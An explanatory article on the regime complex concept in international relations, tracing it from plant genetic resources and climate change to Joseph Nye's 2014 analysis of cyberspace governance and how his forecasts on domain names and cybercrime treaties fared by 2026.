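# How the Regime Complex Concept Moved from Cyberspace Scholarship into Debates on AI Governance

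## What is a regime complex?

A regime complex is a set of international institutions that govern the same subject, none of which is in charge of the others. The concept comes from international relations, the study of politics between states. The legal scholar Kal Raustiala and the political scientist David Victor introduced it in 2004 in *The Regime Complex for Plant Genetic Resources*, an article on who owns seeds and plant genes. Other researchers have since used it for climate change, refugees, biodiversity and food security. The political scientist Joseph Nye applied it to cyberspace in *The Regime Complex for Managing Global Cyber Activities* (2014), and writers on the governance of artificial intelligence (AI) later took it up.

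The concept of a regime complex builds on the older idea of a regime. Stephen Krasner's 1983 volume *International Regimes* defined a regime as the principles, norms, rules and decision-making procedures on which the expectations of states and other actors converge in one area of international affairs. The arrangement that protects the ozone layer is one example. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments share a belief about which chemicals do harm (a principle), accept a duty to give them up (a norm), follow dated schedules for doing so (rules) and meet to revise those schedules (a procedure). The political scientist Robert Keohane argued in the 1980s that self-interested states want such arrangements because they make agreements easier to negotiate and let governments check on one another.

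Researchers had mostly studied regimes one at a time, each built around a core treaty. Raustiala and Victor objected that this work assumed negotiators started with no earlier rules in force. That assumption had become hard to defend, and almost any new set of rules now overlaps with older ones. *The Rise of International Regime Complexity* (Alter and Raustiala, 2018), a review of the field, puts the number of intergovernmental organisations above 2,400, including subsidiary bodies, and the number of international agreements in the hundreds of thousands.

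### Who owns a plant's genes

For most of history nobody owned plant genes. A person could own a particular plant, but anyone could take seeds or cuttings and breed from them. Diplomats later called this rule the "common heritage" of mankind. Raustiala and Victor distinguish "raw" resources, such as a wild flower in a rainforest, from "worked" ones, such as a drug or crop variety that a firm derives from it. Commercial breeding in the 1920s and genetic engineering in the 1970s raised the value of both. Firms in rich countries wanted patents on worked resources. Developing countries, where much of the raw resources are found, at first defended common heritage. From the late 1980s, they instead claimed sovereignty over raw resources and a share of the profits.

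No single conference dealt with these demands. They went to five institutions, which the two scholars call "elemental regimes".

| Institution | Main rule on plant genetic resources | Who dominated it |
|---|---|---|
| International Convention for the Protection of New Varieties of Plants (UPOV, 1961) | Members grant breeders a limited property right in new varieties | Plant breeders |
| UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) | All resources are common heritage (1983), then subject to state sovereignty (1991) | Agriculture ministries |
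| Consultative Group on International Agricultural Research (CGIAR) | Anyone may use the samples in its gene banks | Crop research centres |
| Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD, 1992) | States control access to raw resources and are due a fair share of the benefits | Environment ministries |
| Agreement on Trade-Related Aspects of Intellectual Property Rights (TRIPS, 1994), part of the World Trade Organization (WTO) | Members protect new plant varieties by patents or by a special system | Trade negotiators and patent lawyers |

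The CBD and TRIPS conflicted most. TRIPS required governments to protect the intellectual property of whoever improved a plant. In the CBD, largely the same governments promised to share the profits with the country that had supplied the plant, in language that could be read as placing patents below conservation and development. The United States opposed that language and did not ratify the CBD. To explain why the same states made both commitments, Raustiala and Victor point to who negotiated them. Environment ministers negotiated the CBD with campaign groups present, while trade ministers negotiated TRIPS largely without them.

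Inside a country, a court or legislature would eventually decide which rule prevails. International law has no equivalent ranking of treaties. The WTO had a strong procedure for enforcing its own rules and more political weight than the CBD, but neither had legal priority over the other. Lawyers have rules of thumb, such as that a later treaty prevails over an earlier one, but these are vague, and states dispute the results.

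So governments worked around the conflict, as they did with gene banks. CGIAR had built its collections on open access, which contradicted the CBD's rule of sovereign control. Its managers first tried ignoring the new rule, which angered developing countries. They also tried separating samples collected before 1992 from later ones, but this was expensive and nearly unworkable because a modern crop variety descends from dozens of strains of different national origin. After about a decade of such attempts, states negotiated a new FAO treaty, which they adopted in 2001 and which came into force in 2004, according to *What Kind of Goods Are Plant Genetic Resources for Food and Agriculture?*. It created a shared pool of 35 food crops and 29 feed crops. Companies that sell products based on the pool pay part of their profits into a conservation fund.

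Raustiala and Victor draw several expectations about regime complexes from this history. They expect existing rules to constrain new ones. They also expect conflicts to concentrate at the "joints" between regimes, because negotiators can resolve contradictions within a single treaty fairly quickly. When governments disagree, they adopt broad wording and leave the details to whoever implements it. Governments also sometimes contradict another treaty on purpose to force a renegotiation, a tactic Raustiala and Victor call "strategic inconsistency". The two scholars base these expectations on one case, which they call unusually intricate, and do not present them as a full theory.

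### Climate change and the spectrum

Keohane and Victor (2011), in *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, applied the concept to a much larger subject and described a regime complex as a "loosely-coupled set of specific regimes". Loose coupling means that the parts are only weakly linked, so a dispute in one need not stop cooperation in another. An earlier draft with the same title (Keohane and Victor, 2010) sets out the scale on which this definition depends. The scale runs from a fully integrated institution with comprehensive, hierarchical rules to a scattered group of institutions with no core and few or no links. Nested regimes, which have a core and a partial hierarchy, and regime complexes, which have links but no overall architecture, both fall between these extremes.

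In 2010, climate institutions fell between a single integrated regime and a fragmented set of unconnected institutions. Nearly every state belonged to the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change, but its Kyoto Protocol placed no obligations on developing countries, and the United States never ratified it. Governments had also formed smaller groups, including the Asia Pacific Partnership, which six countries created to work on low-carbon technology, and a seventeen-member forum of major economies. The G20 agreed at its 2009 Pittsburgh summit to reduce fossil fuel subsidies, and the World Bank ran its own funds for forests and adaptation. Some of the largest effects came from agreements with other purposes. Keohane and Victor cite research that found the Montreal Protocol had cut warming gases far more than Kyoto had. They also include a nuclear deal between the United States and India, because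 nuclear power would lower India's emissions.

In a London lecture that November, also titled *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, Keohane (2010) named three conditions behind this outcome: divergent interests, pervasive uncertainty and difficult linkages. Each can move a subject along the scale.

The distribution of interests matters most directly. When nearly all powerful states want similar things across a broad field, they build one institution, and no rival institution lasts. World trade came close to this for decades because each member of the trade agreement gained from concessions it had to extend to all the others. On climate, by contrast, the European Union wanted binding targets with timetables, and the United States did not.

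States that want deep emission cuts must compensate reluctant competitors, and private carbon markets can raise far more money for this than transfers between governments. These states therefore have a reason to link compensation to emission rules, which draws separate institutions together. But paying for flood defences, sharing technology and restraining a country that wants to dim sunlight on its own call for different bargains. Nobody can work out every link among them in advance and write it into one treaty, so the links that do form are partial.

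Uncertainty also pushes governments away from a single treaty. A government that does not know what a commitment will cost, or whether others will keep theirs, has reason to move in small steps that it can revise. The European Union built its emissions market this way, adjusting the rules in successive rounds. The 2010 draft adds that once early movers have shaped their laws around one arrangement, as Europe did around the Kyoto Protocol, they resist starting again.

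Keohane and Victor go on to argue that a regime complex can be better than a comprehensive regime, with two qualifications that are easy to lose. They compare it with the comprehensive regimes that are politically feasible, which leaves open that an ideal treaty would do better still. And the advantage is conditional. In Keohane and Victor's discussion paper for the Harvard Project on Climate Agreements (2010), again titled *The Regime Complex for Climate Change*, the test has six parts:

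- coherence: the parts are compatible and reinforce one another
- accountability: someone can hold actors to a standard and penalise them
- effectiveness: the rules are appropriate and states reasonably comply
- determinacy: the rules are clear enough to support long-term investment
- sustainability: only a large shock would overturn the arrangement
- epistemic quality: the rules agree with the science and can change with it

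The climate complex ranked low on all six qualities. Without such qualities, the paper warns, dispersed institutions can produce chaos and gridlock, with more places where someone can block action. As of 2011, the paper found little reason to expect that the emerging complex would hold warming to two degrees. It argues for working with a regime complex where nothing more integrated is achievable, and that argument depends heavily on its judgement of what is achievable.

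### What should count

By this point the literature had two definitions, and a third soon followed. Raustiala and Victor require that the institutions partly overlap and have no hierarchy among them. Keohane and Victor, and later Nye, require that the institutions be loosely coupled. Amandine Orsini, Jean-Frédéric Morin and Oran Young, in *Regime Complexes* (2013), require three or more regimes on a common subject whose interactions are at least potentially problematic. They drop the requirement that there be no hierarchy.

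Trade in genetically modified crops shows how much depends on which definition is used. In the late 1990s, members of the CBD negotiated a Biosafety Protocol to regulate this trade, while WTO rules forbade discriminatory barriers to trade. Much of the bargaining concerned a "savings clause", a provision meant to shield the WTO rules from any inconsistency with the protocol. Suppose these two regimes were the only ones involved. On the first definition they form a regime complex, since they overlap and neither outranks the other. On the 2013 definition they do not, however much they conflict, because there are only two. On the loose-coupling definition, the answer depends on the links between them. The savings clause is one such link, and without any links the same pair would belong at the fragmented end of the scale. If every court and government accepted that the clause settles which rules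 prevail, the two regimes would not meet the first definition either, because a hierarchy would then exist. Lawyers still dispute whether savings clauses settle this.

The disagreement over hierarchy is more serious. Orsini and her co-authors called the condition of non-hierarchy ambiguous and unnecessary. Alter and Raustiala answer that it produces everything distinctive about politics in a regime complex, because when no one has the final say on which rule takes precedence, a loser in one institution can try to undo the decision in another. Alter and Raustiala accept that some bodies of law claim supremacy. A clause in the UN Charter places it above other treaties, certain basic principles of international law are supposed to override all agreements, and the European Union's top court puts EU law and human rights first. These claims conflict, and all three arose in one European case, *Kadi*.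 A regime complex can therefore include claims to supremacy as long as states and courts keep contesting them.

Scholars also disagree on smaller points. Alter and Meunier, whose 2009 article did much to spread the idea, wrote of "nested, partially overlapping, and parallel" agreements, while Keohane and Victor treat nested regimes as a separate type on their scale. Hollway (2020), in *What makes a "regime complex" complex?*, argues that the usual conditions for complexity are necessary but not sufficient, and that the sufficient condition is dependence among the institutions. Dependence comes in degrees, so on this view the useful question is how complex an arrangement is. That seems a sensible way to handle borderline cases, but it makes the concept harder to apply from a list of treaties alone, which shows overlap much more readily than dependence.

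### Forum shopping and contested multilateralism

When several institutions deal with the same subject, governments can forum shop, which means choosing, leaving or creating institutions according to where they expect the best outcome. They did so often in the dispute over plant genes. Developing countries took the principle of common heritage to the FAO, which was open to all states and where they were dominant. The United States took patents to the trade talks that produced the WTO, where it could offer access to its market in return. Developing countries protested that the World Intellectual Property Organization was the proper place for the subject. They lost that argument, and later tried to win through the CBD some of what they had failed to get in the trade talks.

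Julia Morse and Robert Keohane described a broader pattern in *Contested Multilateralism* (2014), in which dissatisfied actors challenge an existing institution's rules by threatening to leave, pressing for change from within, or setting up a rival. Alter and Raustiala give the example of the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China created as a counterweight to the World Bank and the International Monetary Fund. Despite US efforts to undermine it, the bank pledged 1.7 billion dollars in loans in 2016, its first year. Unlike forum shoppers, who may be content with the existing rules of whichever body they choose, actors in contested multilateralism want to change the rules. A successful challenge can add an institution to the regime complex.

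### Polycentric governance

A related concept comes from Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist who won the Nobel prize in economics in 2009. Ostrom studied common-pool resources, such as fisheries and pastures, where it is hard to keep people out and each person's use leaves less for the rest. She found that communities can govern such resources themselves under certain conditions, whereas many economists had assumed that only private ownership or a government could prevent ruin. Nye observes that these conditions are weaker when a resource is large or has many users. Polycentric governance extends the idea to bigger problems, which are handled by many self-organising and partly independent centres of decision at several levels, from the village to the world.

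The terms "polycentric governance" and "regime complex" can describe the same facts. Jordan, Huitema and colleagues (2015), in *Emergence of polycentric climate governance and its future prospects*, apply "polycentric" to climate governance, which Keohane and Victor had called a regime complex. But for Alter and Raustiala, a regime complex must include more than one international agreement or authority. If a thousand cities adopted climate plans without any treaty, governance would be polycentric but there would be no regime complex. Three treaties with conflicting rules, all drafted by foreign ministries, would form a regime complex with little self-organisation. Both concepts cover California, whose emissions law allows for trading with other countries. A polycentric account treats the state as a decision-making centre in its own right, while Keohane and Victor include it on their climate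 map as one unilateral initiative alongside the treaties and clubs.

### Benefits and costs

Much of the growth in regime complexes was unplanned. Alter and Raustiala stress that adding an institution is usually easier than reforming or closing one. The World Health Organization had existed for half a century when states set up a separate Global Fund to Fight AIDS, Tuberculosis and Malaria, because they wanted something more flexible and closer to the private sector. Rising powers have another reason to create new institutions, since old ones preserve the privileges of the states that founded them. Even treaties meant to be comprehensive tend to leave gaps. After the long and difficult negotiations over the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, other agreements and tribunals still had to deal with fish stocks and territorial claims.

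A regime complex has several advantages. Governments can experiment in one institution without putting the others at risk, and willing states can go ahead when there is no general consensus. More kinds of actor can take part. Competition between institutions can bring new money and ideas, and sometimes leads them to divide the work.

A regime complex mainly burdens those who have to deal with its many institutions, since following a dozen committees takes staff and lawyers. Some problems fall outside every institution's mandate. Responsibility also becomes less clear, which can suit governments. They can take credit for joining an institution, blame it when it fails, and answer critics by pointing to an obligation they accepted elsewhere.

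Scholars have not settled who gains overall from regime complexity. Alter and Raustiala report Daniel Drezner's argument that it favours powerful states, because it weakens the shared rules that once restrained them and gives them more venues they can threaten to leave. Others see openings for weaker players. Tana Johnson, for example, argues that international civil servants gain autonomy because they have more ways around an obstructive state. Alter and Raustiala conclude that the effects vary with the issue and with how far states' preferences agree. They also acknowledge that, as of 2018, researchers had mapped many regime complexes but had done much less to show how operating within one changes what governments do.

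## What did Joseph Nye argue about cyberspace in 2014?

Nye argued that a regime complex governs cyberspace. He saw one well-ordered regime at its centre, for internet addresses and technical standards, surrounded by many looser arrangements for matters such as crime, war, spying and privacy. Nobody was in charge of them all. He expected this to last and thought a single treaty for the whole of cyberspace could do more harm than good.

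Nye was a Harvard political scientist who had written on regimes since the 1970s, at first with Robert Keohane. He had also served as an assistant secretary of defense and chair of the US National Intelligence Council. His paper came out in May 2014, seventeen months after a UN conference in Dubai that led many observers to talk of a new Cold War over the internet.

### The Dubai conference

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN agency for telephone and radio networks, called the December 2012 conference to revise a 1988 treaty on how national telephone networks connect and how their operators pay one another. In 1988 most operators were state monopolies, and the internet hardly existed in most countries. Pepper and Sharp, who worked for the network equipment maker Cisco, describe a payment system in which the country where a call began paid the country where it ended. Rich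 countries made more calls to poor countries than they received from them, often at rates well above cost, so the system subsidized poor countries and brought them hard currency. Internet calls and other ways around the system had since reduced this income.

Governments also disagreed about who should control the internet. It had developed under multi-stakeholder governance, in which companies, engineers and civil society make rules alongside governments. Fidler (2013), in *Internet Governance and International Law*, traces the objections to 2003, when China, with support from developing countries, proposed an international internet organisation and an internet treaty. Critics particularly disliked the position of the Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN), which manages the internet's names and addresses. ICANN is a US non-profit company that in 2012 still answered in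 part to the US Commerce Department.

At Dubai, Russia proposed that all states be given equal rights to manage the internet, including assigning addresses. Western delegations kept this proposal out of the treaty, which does not mention the internet, but they did not block a non-binding resolution that encouraged the ITU to stay involved in internet governance. The treaty also included new articles on network security and unsolicited bulk messages, which the United States feared other governments would use to justify controls on content.

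The figures 89 and 55, which came to stand for the split, count signatures, although Nye calls them the result of a vote. He also does so in a newspaper column of that month, *Safeguarding cyberspace* (2014). According to Fidler, 89 of the 144 delegations with voting rights signed the revised treaty and 55 did not. Some of the 55 may have been undecided. The ITU's *Conference concludes in Dubai with 89 countries having signed the updated International Telecommunication Regulations* quotes the agency's head, Hamadoun Touré, as saying that some members had to consult their capitals first.

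Delegates held one official vote, on a sentence recognising a right of states to access international telecommunication services. Its supporters had in mind sanctions such as those imposed by the US, which had cut off people in Sudan from services like Google. The sentence passed by 77 votes to 33, with 8 abstentions, according to the scholar Milton Mueller, who followed the conference online for the Internet Governance Project. The United States, Britain, Sweden and others then announced they would not sign.

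Pepper and Sharp think this late addition did more than any other dispute to divide the conference. Mueller at first gave a similar explanation, but a few days later, in the Internet Governance Project's *ITU Phobia* (2012), he put more weight on the internet resolution and on the decision to hold votes when the ITU had promised consensus.

Many commentators thought the Dubai meeting had wider significance. Klimburg (2013) suggested in *The Internet Yalta* that it might be the digital equivalent of the Allied powers' 1945 meeting at Yalta, and so begin a long "Internet Cold War" between authoritarian and liberal-democratic countries. An article summarised in the Benton Institute's *A digital cold war?* pointed out that the two camps had the same leading countries as the two sides in the original Cold War.

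Mueller thought such fears were exaggerated. He argued that the ITU has no power to enforce its rules and does not control the internet's standards, its addresses or the routes that data takes. Nye cites both Klimburg and Mueller, and his view is closer to Mueller's. He also calls many of the fears overstated, but he reaches that conclusion through regime theory.

### The Global Commission on Internet Governance

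Nye wrote the paper for the Global Commission on Internet Governance, of which he was a member. The Associated Press' *Global panel to review Internet security* (2014) reported the commission's launch at the World Economic Forum in Davos that January, amid growing concern about breaches of privacy. Two research institutes, the Centre for International Governance Innovation in Canada and Chatham House in London, had set it up to produce a strategy within two years. Carl Bildt, then Sweden's foreign minister, chaired it. It grew to 29 members, including former officials, engineers, company executives and campaigners, and a network of researchers wrote more than fifty papers for it.

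Nye's paper was the first in that series. The Centre for International Governance Innovation reprinted it as the opening chapter of *Who Runs the Internet?*, a collection of research from the Global Commission on Internet Governance. The commission also adopted the paper's main idea. Its final report, *One Internet* (2016), reproduces Nye's map and describes internet governance as part of a regime complex, in wording close to his. Both the commission and the United States favoured multi-stakeholder governance, and Nye's paper treats the US approach to the internet with some sympathy.

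### A core and its surroundings

Nye uses "cyberspace" to mean the internet as well as private networks, mobile phone systems, cables and satellite links. It has a physical layer of equipment, which is mostly located in some state's territory and subject to its laws, and an informational layer, which crosses borders cheaply and is hard for any one government to control. Each layer can affect the other. An attacker with inexpensive software can damage costly machinery, and a government that controls the machinery can influence information far beyond its borders.

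Internet governance is therefore only one part of cyber governance, and the management of names and addresses is only a small part of internet governance. Nye drew the wider subject as an oval containing 21 labelled groups of institutions and activities. ICANN is there, along with engineers' bodies such as the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes many of the technical standards. So are the ITU, the UN Charter and the G20. Other entries are less obvious:

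- the World Bank and the World Trade Organization
- Interpol and a European treaty on cybercrime
- the "Five Eyes", an intelligence alliance of five English-speaking countries
- the decisions of internet service providers about how to route data
- campaign groups such as Freedom House
- independent commissions, including Bildt's own

Nye calls his map of cyberspace governance deliberately incomplete and many of its labels arbitrary. He offers it to broaden a debate that had narrowed to a contest between the UN and the multi-stakeholder camp. Many of the bodies on the map have main purposes other than governing cyberspace, and they bring their own members, sources of power and quarrels to cyber issues. For instance, trade negotiators might end up handling a data privacy dispute between the United States and Europe.

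The map also casts doubt on the idea of two blocs. Some of the governments that opposed the West at Dubai by signing the treaty, including those of Brazil and Indonesia, were not authoritarian. Nye describes such countries as post-colonial or developing states that cared about sovereignty, and he thought help building their own networks or protecting their telephone companies might win some of them over. The Western side was also divided, especially over privacy, and its divisions grew after Edward Snowden revealed the extent of American surveillance in 2013.

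Nye finds a coherent and fairly hierarchical regime at the centre of cyberspace governance, based on the domain name system, which translates the names people type into the numerical addresses that computers use. He finds looser arrangements elsewhere. He places cyberspace as a whole between a single integrated institution and a set of unconnected ones, on the scale that Keohane and Victor developed for climate change.

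Nye uses the concept more broadly than earlier scholars did. In practice he counts any norm, institution or regular activity that helps to govern cyberspace. But a regime complex is by definition made up of regimes, and he says that a regime has some hierarchy among its norms. Several items on his map, such as campaign groups and companies' routing decisions, have no such hierarchy and so are not regimes by that standard. His broad use suits a field in which private firms own most of the equipment, but it makes it harder to say what belongs to the complex than it was for plant genes, where Raustiala and Victor could name five institutions.

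### Why not one treaty?

Nye argued that the regime complex should be left as it was because its loose coupling let countries cooperate on some issues while disagreeing on others. China and the United States, for example, traded over the internet while differing on human rights and content control. Countries could likewise cooperate against cybercrime without first agreeing on espionage or the laws of war. He thought a treaty for all of cyberspace could be counterproductive because it might put this cooperation at risk.

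Nye does not explain how the damage would occur, but presumably governments in a single negotiation could make agreement on one issue depend on any other, and a government that objected to one clause might reject the whole text. The Dubai negotiations are an example, although Nye does not use them this way. Delegates were close to agreeing on a telecommunications treaty when the clause on states' access, which arose from a dispute about sanctions, helped drive dozens of them away.

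Nye makes one exception. He allows that a treaty limited to domain names and basic standards might make sense, because interference with them could break up the internet.

Nye also takes from Keohane and Victor the claim that a regime complex lacks coherence but gains flexibility, which is an advantage where technology changes quickly. Like-minded states can form a club, try out a norm among themselves and invite others to join later. Nye compares the parts of cyberspace on four dimensions he chose himself, rather than applying Keohane and Victor's six tests.

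### Seven issues on four dimensions

Nye's first dimension, "depth", is how far the rules on an issue fit together into an ordered whole. "Coherence depth" is a safer name, since writers on treaty design use "depth" for how strict the obligations are. Breadth is the number of states and other actors that have accepted the norms, whether or not they obey them. Fabric is the mix of actors, which is tight when states dominate an issue and loose when companies, engineers or other private actors lead. Compliance is how widely actors follow the norms.

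Nye rated seven issues, and added that a fuller list could include trade, intellectual property and development.

| Issue | Fabric | Coherence depth | Breadth | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domain names and standards | Loose | High | High | High |
| Crime | Mixed | High | Medium | Mixed |
| War and sabotage | Tight | Medium | Low | Low |
| Espionage | Mixed | Low | Low | Low |
| Privacy | Mixed | Medium | Low | Mixed |
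| Content control | Loose | Low | Low | Low |
| Human rights | Loose | Medium | Medium | Low |

**Domain names and standards.** Coherence depth is high because the names form a single hierarchy. At its top is the root zone, the master list of endings such as .com. If networks used different lists, the same name could lead to different places. Breadth is also high because almost all internet users depend on this arrangement. The fabric is loose. Engineers at the IETF decide by what they call "rough consensus and running code" rather than by voting, and private companies choose which standards to build into their products. Governments can advise ICANN but cannot vote. Compliance is high because, as of 2014, no state had concluded that it would gain by leaving.

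Nye attributes this success to a strong shared interest in staying connected and to the fact that Americans had set the first standards, which later users found easier to keep than to replace. He also concludes from the row that a loose fabric does not imply weak or incoherent rules, since the issue on which states had the least control had the most orderly regime.

**Crime.** The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest, gives this issue a coherent set of rules, so its depth is high. Its breadth is only medium. By 2014, 42 states had ratified the convention, but Russia, China and many post-colonial countries objected to its European origin and to duties they saw as intruding on their sovereignty. Some developing countries expected high enforcement costs and few benefits, because they had few companies that criminals would target.

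Compliance is mixed, partly because some companies absorb the losses from an attack rather than report it and risk losing customers and attracting regulators. This underreporting makes it hard for insurers to develop a market. Governments may also consider the total losses too small to act on. Nye gives an upper estimate of 400 billion dollars a year and equates it with 0.05 per cent of world output, but world output was then above 70 trillion dollars, so the correct share is about 0.5 per cent. The correction weakens his suggestion that states could reasonably ignore the cost. He proposes following the principle behind many extradition laws, under which two countries cooperate only on acts that are crimes in both. That would let democracies help authoritarian states fight fraud without helping them punish dissent.

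The table is less exact than it looks. Nye gives no rule for assigning the ratings, so a second researcher could not reproduce them. He does not say how many states separate medium breadth from low, or whose behaviour counts towards compliance. It is also sometimes unclear what he is rating. Nearly every state has accepted the UN Charter, and in 2013 a UN group of government experts agreed that the laws of war apply in cyberspace, yet the table gives war low breadth. This is perhaps because Nye had in mind the *Tallinn Manual*, whose limited acceptance he discusses in the accompanying text. The manual is an attempt by legal scholars from NATO countries to work out what the laws of war require in cyberspace, which makes it a different and much narrower set of norms. It is also hard to know what low compliance means for espionage, where there are few rules.

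In five of the seven rows the table also disagrees with Nye's own text.

| Issue | In the table | In the text |
|---|---|---|
| War | Low compliance | Mixed compliance |
| Crime | Mixed fabric | Loose fabric |
| Espionage | Mixed fabric | Loose fabric |
| Privacy | Medium coherence depth, mixed compliance | Lacks both, though an earlier passage also calls compliance mixed |
| Human rights | Medium coherence depth and breadth | Lacks both |

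The text better supports the description "mixed" for war, because it includes evidence of both attacks and restraint. Nye mentions Stuxnet, the software that damaged Iran's nuclear centrifuges, and the cyber attacks that accompanied Russia's invasion of Georgia in 2008. He also cites press reports that the United States held back from cyber attacks in Iraq and Libya, partly because it could not be sure of sparing civilians.

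The contrast between domain names and all the other issues appears in both the table and the text, so these discrepancies don't affect it. But they make it risky to treat any single rating as a measurement, or to compare two issues whose ratings are close.

### Three theories of change

To consider where these rules might go, Nye turns to three theories of international relations, which he regards as complementary.

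Realists hold that the most powerful state creates and maintains a regime. That state gains the most from an orderly system, so it is willing to bear the burden of maintaining it and to punish those who benefit without contributing. As its power declines, the regime becomes harder to maintain. This theory implies that the internet will fragment as American control weakens. By 2014 China had twice as many internet users as the United States, and the US government had announced that it would relax its supervision of ICANN. Some experts feared that authoritarian governments would then try to use the root zone to censor their opponents.

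Liberal institutionalists, like Keohane in the 1980s, start from self-interest and expect states to build regimes when cooperation benefits them. This explains why there is a regime for domain names, where nearly everyone wants the same thing, but none for espionage, where interests diverge.

Constructivists ask how states come to see something as their interest. Social movements and communities of experts can change that view over time, and in a new field governments may not yet know what they want. Nye uses this theory to explain how norms develop and why norms on privacy, content and human rights remained fragmented. He counts the IETF and the Internet Society, a non-profit group that supports the internet's development, among the relevant expert communities.

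Nye finds the realist prediction the least convincing. He argues that America had declined less than the number of users suggested, since eight of the ten largest information companies were American and Americans participated disproportionately in the IETF. Looser American control over ICANN could even strengthen it by removing a grievance.

He also points to regimes that outlived American dominance. The United States was by far the largest trading nation when governments founded the world trade system in 1947. China, which later overtook it, joined the World Trade Organization and accepted unfavourable rulings. America's nuclear monopoly ended in the 1940s, but later treaties and export controls helped hold the number of nuclear states to nine, rather than the twenty-five people had expected in the 1960s. These cases show that a regime can survive its founder's decline, but not how often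 that happens, because Nye picked two examples that favour his view.

### Learning, as in 1960

Nye also used the history of nuclear weapons as a rough guide to timing. He wrote that states understood their interests in cyberspace about as well as they had understood nuclear technology in 1960. The first arms control treaty, a partial ban on nuclear tests, followed in 1963, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1968. For the comparison, he cites his earlier article, Nye (2011), *Nuclear Lessons for Cyber Security?*. The 2014 paper does not explain why he chose 1960. One possible reason is that the bomb was then fifteen years old, and Nye dates the internet's rise to economic importance to the fifteen years before he wrote.

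The comparison is about how governments learn. In 1960 they had possessed nuclear weapons for some time without working out which limits would serve them, and the absence of a treaty did not mean that none was possible. An older article, Nye (1987), *Nuclear learning and U.S.–Soviet security regimes*, found no overall regime in the security relationship between the two superpowers, but it did find regimes on particular issues. The 2014 paper similarly divides cyberspace by issue.

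Nye acknowledges that private companies and non-profit groups have a far larger role in cyberspace than they had in nuclear affairs. As a result, more kinds of actors have to learn, and governments cannot settle everything among themselves.

The evidence of learning so far was mixed. In April 2014 Brazil hosted NETmundial, a conference on internet governance with 800 participants from governments, companies, civil society and the technical world. Nye thought the two camps seemed somewhat less divided there than at Dubai, although he wrote in a newspaper that the conference had ended without a consensus on global cyber governance. More countries were joining the Budapest convention. Forty-one states had agreed to use an existing arms export arrangement to stop sales of spyware to authoritarian governments, and the United States and China had set up a working group on cyber issues in 2013.

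Pessimists pointed to a loss of trust. Some dated it to the attacks on Estonia in 2007, others to the creation of US Cyber Command in 2009, the discovery of Stuxnet in 2010, or Snowden's disclosure that American intelligence had undermined encryption standards.

### The forecasts

Nye argued that nobody could predict the norms of cyberspace, because the technology, the interests at stake and people's understanding of both were changing too fast. He expected liberal institutionalist and constructivist theories to explain those changes better than theories about the decline of a dominant power. But he considered it clear that a single overarching regime for cyberspace was unlikely "any time soon". He expected much of the existing fragmentation to persist and the regime complex to keep evolving somewhere between one coherent legal structure and complete disorder.

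Nye expected issues within the regime complex to develop at different speeds, with some advancing and others going backwards in depth (the coherence of their rules), breadth and compliance. He saw crime as a promising area for agreement between states because they share an interest in stopping criminals who exploit them all, though the agreement might cover only help with legal and forensic work. He thought trade negotiations might produce compromises on privacy. On war, states could declare how they would behave, take steps to build confidence and agree on rough rules of conduct, even if formal arms control might not be suitable.

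Nye expected agreement to spread outwards from small groups. Like-minded states might first act together to avoid destabilising behaviour, then try to bring in others through means ranging from formal negotiation to development aid.

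## Did Nye's account of cyberspace hold up?

Nye's description has mostly held up. Twelve years after he published it, cyberspace still has no single regime, the domain name system has not fragmented, and governments have built new institutions alongside the old ones. It is much harder to show that these institutions have restrained anyone.

Nye's safest forecast was that no overarching regime would appear "any time soon". He set no date, and there was little risk in predicting no change so soon after Dubai. The two main agreements that states have since reached at the UN each deal with one issue. One is a convention on cybercrime, and the other set up a permanent forum on how states behave in cyberspace. Russia wants to go further, and its delegation called for legally binding agreements on information security at the forum's first working session in July 2026, according to *Substantive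 work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026), an account by NAMIB, a Russian association.

### The domain-name core

When Nye wrote, the United States had only announced that it would loosen its supervision of the internet's root zone. It gave up that role on 1 October 2016, when the Commerce Department let its contract with ICANN expire. Responsibility passed to ICANN and the companies, engineers, campaigners and governments that take part in it. The ITU gained none of this responsibility, and the authoritarian takeover that some experts had feared did not happen.

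The hardest test came days after Russia's full-scale invasion in February 2022, when the government of Ukraine, a democracy, asked ICANN to remove Russian domains such as .ru from the root zone. ICANN refused, saying it had to stay neutral. Russia had already passed a law in 2019 providing for a national name system in case the country lost its outside connections. But well into the 2020s, no major country had given up the shared root.

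This fits Nye's explanation that nearly everyone gains from staying connected. The core is also easier to preserve because it does very little. Governments can share a list of names and still block the sites on it. A task force of the Council on Foreign Relations (2022), an American research institute, headed one of its findings "A Divided Internet", but this did not contradict Nye's forecast about the core. Nye had given the rules on content control low ratings.

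### Two treaties on crime

Nye thought crime was ripe for agreement. Governments have agreed more on crime than on war or espionage, but in two treaties with rival origins.

The Budapest convention has nearly doubled its membership, from 42 states in 2014 to 82 in May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Papua New Guinea becomes the 82nd Party to the Convention on Cybercrime* (2026). Its influence extends beyond its members. By the Council of Europe's count, 134 states had brought their criminal law into line with it by December 2025, up from 70 in 2013. Dozens of others were still revising their laws to comply. The Council sponsors the convention, so this count is its own measure of success, and passing a law is easier than helping a foreign police force. A protocol on sharing electronic evidence, which opened for signature in May 2022, had 52 signatures but only two ratifications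 by December 2025, according to CADE's *Council of Europe report shows near-global adoption of cybercrime laws*.

Russia never accepted the Budapest convention and tried to replace it with another treaty. According to EU Cyber Direct, a European cyber diplomacy project, European Union governments consistently opposed this. In 2019 Russia and its supporters won a vote in the UN General Assembly to set up a drafting committee open to every UN member. This was a clear case of contested multilateralism. The Assembly adopted the resulting convention on 24 December 2024, and states began signing it in Hanoi ten months later.

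| | Budapest convention | UN convention |
|---|---|---|
| Opened for signature | 2001 | October 2025 |
| Ratified or joined | 82 states (May 2026) | 3 states (December 2026) |
| In force | Since 2004 | Only after 40 states join |
| United States | Party | Has not signed |
| Russia and China | Not parties | Signed, have not ratified |

The two treaties conflict less than their origins suggest. The UN text largely repeats the Budapest definitions, although its scope is broader, according to Digital Watch's *Ad Hoc Committee on Cybercrime*. The Dutch Treaty Database's *United Nations Convention against Cybercrime* lists Iran and North Korea as signatories, as well as France, Germany and Britain. Papua New Guinea signed the UN convention in October 2025 and joined the Budapest convention about six months later. A government can evidently belong to both, and may choose between them case by case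 when it wants evidence or a suspect from abroad.

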